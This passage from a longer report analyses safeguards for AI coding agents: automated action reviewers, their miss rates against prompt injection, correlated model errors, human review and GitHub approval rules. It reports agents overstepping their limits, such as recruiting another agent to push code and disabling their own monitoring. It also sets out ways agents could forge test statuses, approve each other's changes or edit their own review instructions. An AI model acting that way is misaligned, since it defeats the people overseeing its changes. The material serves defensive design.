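The company also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's counterpart to Auto-review, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

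The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. A developer guarding a live database would probably look harder. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reasonably describes auto mode as a large improvement for someone who would otherwise switch the prompts off, and "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each one carefully.

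### OpenAI's warning

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing these cases but doesn't expect such systems ever to offer the deterministic guarantees of a policy check in ordinary code. Auto-review also isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could word a request to look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

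Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the attackers had tuned the scenarios on an older Claude model, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Comparing the two Codex figures is more useful because the model and the attacks were the same. The success rate also depends heavily on the agent under review. Without any extra safeguard, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, a lower rate than for Codex with Auto-review.

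### What the reviewer reads

Auto-review and auto mode differ most in what they show the reviewer. Codex's reviewer reads tool results, so text that misled Codex can also reach the reviewer. In auto mode, Anthropic gives the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Without tool results or the agent's messages, the reviewer can't be misled by instructions injected into those results or by the agent's arguments for its actions. Anthropic also tested a reviewer that saw the full transcript, and it was worse at catching overeager actions.

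If an agent asks to cancel a particular job that the user never named, a reviewer that doesn't see the tool results can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. The design is still closer to an independent review, because a manipulation has to fool the agent and then produce an action that looks justified to a reviewer with different information.

Anthropic's auto mode also checks work that one agent delegates to another. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews each task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the user's words are still available for comparison. When the work comes back, auto mode reviews the subagent's actions but only attaches a warning.

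This might have helped in the invoicing example, depending on how the customer's request entered the system. If the planner had read it as a document, the reviewer would not have seen it, and a task to remove an access check would have looked like the agent's own idea. If the software had passed it in as the user's message, the task would have looked like something the user wanted.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from the company's own staff sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request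 as permission to overwrite the pull request's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence", a term that would also describe the forged page in Lisichkin's test repository.

Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before deciding, because a command that runs a script may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The block rate is about four times OpenAI's refusal rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because each company's sandbox and rules decide which actions reach the reviewer. Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on synthetic cases and 6,122 labelled actions from internal use. They also ran cases repeatedly to find those where its answer kept changing. They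 don't publish the share of dangerous actions it misses, which is what a security team would most want to know.

### Agents that review and approve code

Auto-review judges single actions. Anthropic also uses agents to judge finished changes to Claude Code. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and changes go through several layers of checks before a merge. Agents search each pull request for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on every finding, and a separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

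The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. A strict separation of duties would require a second person, so the agents' reviews have to replace the review a colleague used to do.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. That is good evidence that the agents catch ordinary bugs, although the process has other layers and the models may have improved over the same months. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would still have risen by a fifth. Reversals also count only problems that somebody noticed, so a missing ownership check could stay in the code for months without adding to the figure.

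More review doesn't always settle a question. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to the developer who writes as paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider.

A second Anthropic account, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, describes a task loop that started to form by itself. One agent investigates alerts and can read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but can't release code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance on Slack to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach, which is also the lesson of Google's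 triage agent.

In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) presented the company's review agents as a way to catch bugs in pull requests that people only skim. By November, Anthropic was also letting customers use Claude to approve changes. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reported the launch of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, with a feature that lets Claude approve changes to whichever files a company chooses. Unlike the approvals at Bashi AI, these carry Claude's name. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that a rule letting Claude approve changes doesn't start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement.

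### What a second reviewer adds

All these systems miss some dangerous actions, so an obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. This helps less the more the two reviewers miss the same actions. If each misses a share *p* of dangerous actions and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

Auto-review failed to refuse 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions (*p* = 9.7%). As an illustration, suppose a second reviewer had the same failure rate. OpenAI has not tested such a pair.

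| Correlation *r* | Both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 4.4% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 45% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 0% |

The last column is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An independent second reviewer would cut the misses to about a tenth, but one whose correlation with the first is 0.5 would cut them by less than half.

### How often models share errors

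The value of 0.39 in the table is the average correlation between two models' errors, as measured by Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models.

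Kohli converts this into a number of effective independent votes. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, the formula is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which gives 2.18 for nine judges. However many judges one adds, *n* can't rise above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it looks, since the nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

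The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of these items are ambiguous. The ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the result, since the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a different task in which the models chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance. Asking the models to reason step by step also raised the correlation. Kohli cautions that code review may behave differently, so 0.39 is only a reasonable guess for two reviewing agents.

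An earlier and larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on some tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

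This isn't the same quantity as *r*. A reviewer that can only approve or refuse can be wrong about a dangerous action only by approving it, so the relevant measure is how often two reviewers both approve one. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Better reviewers will miss fewer dangerous actions, but the ones they do miss may be harder for another good reviewer to catch.

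### Models that review their own work

Two copies of a model can share a blind spot, regardless of who wrote the code they review. A model may also be more lenient toward work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues tested a version of this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

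For code, the closest evidence comes from OpenAI, where the same underlying model powers both Codex, which writes code, and the reviewer that checks it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. In a separate test on bugs that people had already found, the reviewer consistently caught a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code. This gap grew when the reviewer had less time to reason.

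Both results are consistent with the model being worse at spotting its own mistakes, but neither shows that it is. The bugs in Codex's code may be harder to find, since Codex has probably fixed the easy ones before opening the pull request. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that one kind of code may be harder to check than the other, and judge the reviewer "similarly effective" on both. A better test would be to give the same buggy change to two reviewers, one of them the model that wrote it.

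### Whether a different model family helps

Paddo argues that Anthropic's process lacks a second model, because every reviewer in it is Claude. Clinton claims that the company's reviewing agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow focus, but he gives no measurement. Narrow roles give the agents different inputs, which helped in Cursor's swarm, but the agents still run on the same underlying model.

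*Claude Reviewing Claude* (Paddo, 2026) reports from a personal log that, over five weeks, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of those reviews, they found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One of the bugs let a user read another user's files, much like the missing ownership check in the invoicing example. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, so the extra reviews also created work.

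The log has several weaknesses, most of which paddo points out. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so Claude may never have seen some of the bugs. The log also includes no second review by Claude for comparison, which might have found some of the same bugs.

That last gap matters less given another of paddo's tests, which repeated the same programming tasks several times. Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one task in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in all four runs, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. On another task, every model from every company failed.

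Kohli found a much smaller benefit from pairing models from different companies. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. In the illustration above, that would lower the share of actions that both reviewers miss from 4.8% to 4.4%. The three most closely correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation.

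These results can be reconciled because Kohli's same-company pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whereas paddo ran one model repeatedly. If a model usually repeats its own misses, *r* for two copies is close to 1, and replacing one copy with almost any other model helps a lot. Which companies made the two models seems to matter much less than whether the models differ. Nobody has yet tested this directly on malicious code changes, where an attacker might also find one passage of text that misleads both models.

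### People as reviewers

People seem to share fewer errors with each other than models do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people provides between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer most of them chose was treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would not have been counted.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers and a model judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, which makes it possible to work out how a person and a model perform together.

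| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the model were also harder for people to catch. Adding the testers as second reviewers would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. A second reviewer has to be good at the job as well as different from the first, and someone who has clicked through 50 prompts is different from the model but not very good at the job.

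People do better when they have a whole task to examine, though not as well as they think. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues from the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

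Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks. They fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. For 34 of the 43 missed defects with a confidence rating, they had rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python helped (beginners fixed 17% of defects and advanced programmers 57%), but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

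A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only for a short time. When a task with an obvious failure came immediately before a silent defect, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second result comes from only 11 cases, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. In real work, dozens of correct changes may separate one failure from the next.

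The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar code, with no consequences for mistakes, so a senior engineer who knows the system would probably catch more. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than most reviewers see, which should have kept the participants alert.

Records from actual reviews are harder to interpret. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study in which, as reviewers saw more pull requests written by AI, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they left 22% fewer comments on the code. Reviewers may have grown careless, or the code may have improved. Waiting times for pull requests more than tripled, which at least suggests that the reviewers had too much to do.

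The difference between success and failure in the Singapore study was how much effort participants put into the particular task. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a smaller share of the time typing, which is consistent with more reading and thinking. Many of those who missed a defect did run checks, but these were too general to expose it. The engineers at Bashi AI likewise found reviews useful when the review tested a change against something outside it. A company that wants this kind of review has to send its reviewers few enough changes that they can spend the extra five minutes on each.

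## Review rules that separate the author, the approver and the controls

Even careful review protects a repository only if no change can bypass it. At Bashi AI, a single misled session could have approved a change, merged it and switched off the approval rule. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this, but its usual versions compare different things, and some work much better for agents than others.

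### Three kinds of separation

Static separation never lets one account hold two conflicting permissions. For example, a company could give its coding agent an account that can propose changes but can't approve any, even those written by other agents. An auditor can check this by reading a list of permissions. The rule is inflexible, though, since a team of three can't easily reserve one person for approvals.

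Dynamic separation lets an account hold both coding and reviewing permissions but not use both in the same session. An agent might start as either a coder or a reviewer, and the system would withhold the other role's credential until the session ended. This is a weak barrier for agents because a new session takes seconds to start and may begin by reading the old one's handoff, in which case the reviewer starts with the coder's assumptions.

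History-based separation, which some writers treat as a form of dynamic separation, depends on the record of each item. An agent can write one change and approve another, but the system refuses its approval of a change it wrote. For a change *c*, the rule is

author(*c*) ≠ approver(*c*),

where both sides are accounts. What the company really cares about is who decides what those accounts do. If control(*x*) is whoever steers account *x*, the condition it wants is

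control(author(*c*)) ≠ control(approver(*c*)).

When each account belongs to one person, the second condition nearly always follows from the first. With agents it often doesn't, because one engineer may run sessions through two accounts, or one attacker's text may have reached both agents. Software can check the first condition from its records, but the second depends on how the company sets up its agents.

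### What the standards ask for

The US standards agency NIST covers separation of duties in control AC-5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to decide for itself which duties need separating, document them, and define access permissions that support the separation.

In its discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST advises that people who administer access controls should not also administer audits, and that organisations should consider all their systems together because violations can span several. Both points apply well to agents, although the text is about individuals. Bashi AI's agents changed the protection settings and also helped write the log of those changes. Cline required approval in its production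 workflow, but npm, a separate system, accepted packages without it.

P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing software supply-chain risks, suggests not allowing contracted developers to move their own code into production. A company can apply almost the same rule to a coding agent by withholding deployment credentials from it.

SLSA, a framework that grades how well a supplier protects its software from tampering, is stricter about who must agree to a change. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, added a Source Track for writing, reviewing and managing source code. The track's highest level, described in SLSA's *Source*, requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader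 and a reviewer, or two different reviewers.

An agent can't count as one of the two parties, so a change that an agent uploads under its own account needs two human reviewers. A company that requires only one human approval for its agents' changes doesn't meet this level, though its rule may look like a two-party rule.

SLSA allows a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates third-party packages, provided that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. An agent might meet this condition and still be unsafe to exempt, because a prompt injection changes what the agent does without touching its codebase. I would not grant the exception to any agent that reads text from strangers.

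Two other SLSA requirements are relevant to the failures at Bashi AI. An approval applies to the final revision in a specific context, such as one branch, so reviewed code that moves to another branch normally needs a new review. Enforcement must also be continuous, so a company that suspends a control even briefly and adds a change has to re-establish the control from a new revision. The script that switched off approvals for ten seconds would have broken that continuity.

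in-toto, another supply-chain framework, attests who performed each step, as Manji notes. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and the cryptographic keys allowed to sign for each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record of the files that went in and came out. Such a plan could require different keys for the coder and the reviewer, and a later check would expose a missing step or a file altered between steps. A misled reviewer would still produce a valid record.

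### What GitHub's rules compare

Under GitHub's basic rule, whether someone can approve a pull request depends on their earlier role in it. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says that authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and that a person who assigned an issue to Copilot, GitHub's own agent, cannot approve the resulting pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says instead that the requester's approval "won't count toward the required number", but under either wording someone else has to approve.

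The rule sensibly treats the person who chose the task as a kind of author. It works only if GitHub has a record of who that person was, as it does for Copilot. When another company's agent works through its own bot account, GitHub may have no such record, and the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions could presumably approve the result as if they were an independent reviewer.

The author of a pull request is the account that opened it, but other accounts with write access can add commits. One agent could therefore add code to another's pull request and approve it without breaking the basic rule. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an optional setting that requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. The setting leaves older approvals in place. If a team is worried that someone will add unapproved code to an approved pull request,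 GitHub recommends dismissing old approvals whenever the changes differ from what the reviewer saw.

The two settings cover different gaps, and a team can use both. *Branch protection rules*, a standard from the UK Health Security Agency, makes both mandatory. Manji had not tested whether GitHub counts a routine update from the main branch as a push that needs approval, so he couldn't say whether the last-push setting would have blocked any of the approvals his agents submitted.

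He suggests making approval a human task with a code-owners file that lists only people. This file assigns parts of the code to accounts or teams, and GitHub can require an owner's approval for any change to those parts. Agents could still comment and review, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. Bashi AI had not yet tried this.

According to GitHub's *About code owners*, owners are accounts. The page describes no check that a person is behind each one, so the company has to keep agents off the list itself. Anyone with write access can edit the file that lists the owners unless that file has an owner too. Changes to files without an owner need only an approval from any account with write access, and GitHub skips lines it can't parse, so a typing error could remove a protection. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so an author can't change who must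 approve a pull request by editing the list in that same pull request.

Exceptions can undo all these settings. Administrators can merge without approval if the rules don't apply to them, and a ruleset can exempt chosen roles, teams or apps. When a reviewer who requested changes is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the review, unless the team restricts who may do so. That restriction matters for agents because their tokens may let them dismiss reviews, as the token in Google's repository did.

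### When Copilot's approval counts

GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop its Actions service from approving pull requests, because a user could have an automated job give the approval that was meant to come from a second person. It left such approvals enabled by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

The September 2026 option for Copilot allows an agent's approval to meet the approval requirement. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, which does not affect merging. GitHub explains that new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's, and that a large company can keep the feature off in all its repositories.

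Suppose an engineer's coding agent writes a change, the engineer opens the pull request without reading it closely, and Copilot approves it. In a repository that requires one approval, the change can merge even though the engineer is the only person who has seen it. Under SLSA's definition, only one trusted person took part.

A change might have no human author. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If Copilot's approvals also count on those pull requests, Copilot could be both author and approver under two account names, which would satisfy the rule on accounts but defeat its purpose. An administrator should test this before turning approvals on.

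An earlier change gives the author some influence over the reviewer. In July, GitHub (2026) made Copilot read its review instructions from the branch under review instead of the branch that will receive the change, so that teams could test new instructions before merging them. But a pull request can now alter the instructions for its own review, something GitHub prevents for code owners.

This risk was small while Copilot only commented, but it matters more when Copilot's approval can clear a merge, even if no author means harm. GitHub encourages teams to use a file called AGENTS.md to describe which patterns in their code are intentional. In the invoicing example, a helpful coder might add a line to that file saying that the login service checks who owns an invoice. Copilot would then read the customer's false claim as background about the project.

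Administrators who let Copilot approve pull requests should prevent it from approving changes to its own instruction files and assign those files a human owner. They should also check how GitHub treats a pull request that changes both permitted and excluded files.

### Adding the rules one at a time

Suppose the invoicing company starts out much like Bashi AI. Its planning, coding, reviewing and merging agents all work through two engineers' accounts, one of which has administrator rights. The company then adds five rules, one at a time.

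| Rule added | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | An agent acting as an engineer, or using permissions its job doesn't need | One agent approving another's harmful change |
| Approval credentials only for people | A misled agent supplying the required approval | Code added after a person approves |
| Approval of an exact revision | A late addition or a swapped version | An action that a forged comment or test result sets off |
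| Triggers agents can't forge | An agent starting another by imitating an authorised signal | An agent that edits the rules or the triggers |
| Controls agents can't change | An agent lowering the requirement or exempting itself | A false premise that everyone accepts |

Separate identities give each agent its own account and only the permissions it needs. The coder can no longer deploy code, and the records show which agent did what. But the agents now have four accounts with which to approve each other's work, instead of two. Manji points out that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. An injected instruction could therefore lead the planner to approve the coder's change, and GitHub would record the author and approver as different accounts.

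The company closes that gap by listing only people as code owners and requiring an owner's approval. An attacker who controls the reviewing agent can still make it post praise, but that doesn't count as the required approval. This works only if the engineers also keep their own logins away from the agents. A session that can use an engineer's open browser could approve as that engineer, and nothing on GitHub would look wrong. Manji makes the same point about records of who decided what, which are independent evidence only if they arrive through a channel the agent can't use.

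After a person approves a sound change, the coder may add something to it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of attackers who wait until just before the merge to do this. The company therefore makes GitHub cancel approvals when the code changes, and the merger names the exact commit it intends to merge. Bashi AI's merge script already named the verified commit to guard against a late push. Working branches need the same protections if anyone relies on approvals given there.

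The merger still needs a signal to start. If any collaborator can start it with a comment, an attacker can post that comment through the planner's account, as in Google's repository. A better design starts the merger only when GitHub itself reports that every condition holds, and lets only named people release tasks that use sensitive credentials.

Test results are also easy to forge, because GitHub lets any person or program with write access set the status of any check. Unless the ruleset names the app that must report the result, the coding agent could mark its own tests as passed.

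An agent that can edit the controls can bypass all of these protections, so the last rule bars agents from editing them. The controls include the branch settings, the code-owners file, the files that define automated jobs, and the instructions for reviewing agents. On some plans, GitHub can also block any commit that changes chosen files. This rule matters even when there is no attacker. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

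This rule is difficult to apply to tests because agents have to write them, and locking every test would stop most useful work. The company can instead assign a human owner to the tests for logins, payments and access to customers' data, and let the coder manage the rest.

### A false premise with perfect records

The customer's sentence about the login service can still pass through the company's system after all five additions. The planner treats it as true and writes a task under its own account. The coder removes the ownership check, and the reviewing agent comments that the change matches the task. An engineer approves that exact revision, the proper signal starts the merger, and nobody has altered a setting. Any customer can now export another customer's invoices, even though every record of who did what is correct.

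The rules still help, because a person now has to make the decision and no agent can make it in that person's name. Whether the engineer catches the problem depends on what the pull request shows. The engineer may quickly approve a change described as "remove redundant check", but is more likely to question it if the description includes a label stating that the claim came from a customer and that no agent has verified it. The system could add that label in ordinary code when the request arrives and carry it through each later task, much as CaMeL does with values.

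Having a human own the access tests also helps. The coder has to delete one of those tests to make its change pass, so the pull request goes to the engineer responsible for access, who is more likely to know what the login service does. That engineer can log in to a test copy as one customer and try to export another customer's invoice. The check takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on anything the customer, the planner or the coder wrote.

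### The cost in time and attention

At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour before the team began working under the approval rule to 21.7 hours afterwards. Manji doesn't attribute the increase to the rule, because in the same weeks the team also changed its tests, merged pull requests one at a time and worked through a backlog. The number of approvals per reviewer is more useful for estimating how much work the rule creates. Over 28 reviewer-days (a reviewer-day is a day on which one account approved something), the two engineers' accounts gave 259 approvals that still stood, or about 9 per reviewer-day.

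SLSA's two-person requirement would have been hard to meet at that pace. The team merged 263 changes into its main branch in the two weeks of full enforcement, nearly all of them at least partly written by agents. Two human approvals per change would make 526 approvals, or about 57 reviewer-days at the same rate. Three people have only 42 days between them in two weeks, even if they work every weekend. Agents also helped the engineers with at least some of these reviews, so people who did all the reading themselves would probably need longer.

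A large company would need far more reviewers. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day. At Bashi AI's rate, giving each change one human approval would take over 3,000 reviewers. Larger pull requests would reduce the number of approvals, but they would be harder to read.

Some companies will therefore reserve human approval for the riskiest steps. GitHub does this by default with Copilot's pull requests, where automated jobs wait for a person's approval because they may have access to credentials. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that the wait slows testing and lets administrators remove it. Removing it seems reasonable for jobs that have no access to credentials and share nothing with jobs that do. Cline's shared cache shows why the second condition needs checking too.

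Rulesets can make the same distinction by file. A company can require up to ten approvals from a particular team for changes to its login code and none for changes to its help pages. This focuses reviewers' attention on the protected files, but it works only if most dangerous changes are in those files.

Let *s* be the share of dangerous changes that fall in that category. Suppose reviewers catch a share *a* of dangerous changes when they have to review everything, and a larger share *b* when they review only the protected category. Selective review catches more if

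*sb* > *a*.

The programmers in the Singapore study fixed 28% of silent defects in their first round and 51% in their second. If those were the catch rates for hurried and careful review, carefully reviewing only one category of changes would catch more dangerous changes than hurriedly reviewing everything, as long as the category contained more than about 55% of them. The study didn't test this comparison, so the 55% figure is only an illustration. But it suggests that a rough list of what to review can be good enough if it gives reviewers time to read carefully.

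Deciding what goes on the list is harder. The text that misled the coder can also mislead an agent that judges each change's risk. A list of files avoids this but could miss the invoice export, which might look like an ordinary file about dates and columns. I would add conditions that ordinary code can check, such as whether a change deletes a test, affects permissions or began with an outsider's request. At a company that gets many outside requests, the last condition could send people a lot of harmless work to review, so it may need to apply only when another warning sign is present.

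People should also review a random sample of the changes outside the category to find what the list misses. If they examine 300 and find nothing dangerous, the share of dangerous changes in that group is probably below 1%, or below 2% if reviewers catch only half of the dangerous ones. Sampling works better against ordinary mistakes than against attacks, because an attacker needs only one change to get through and can choose when to send it.
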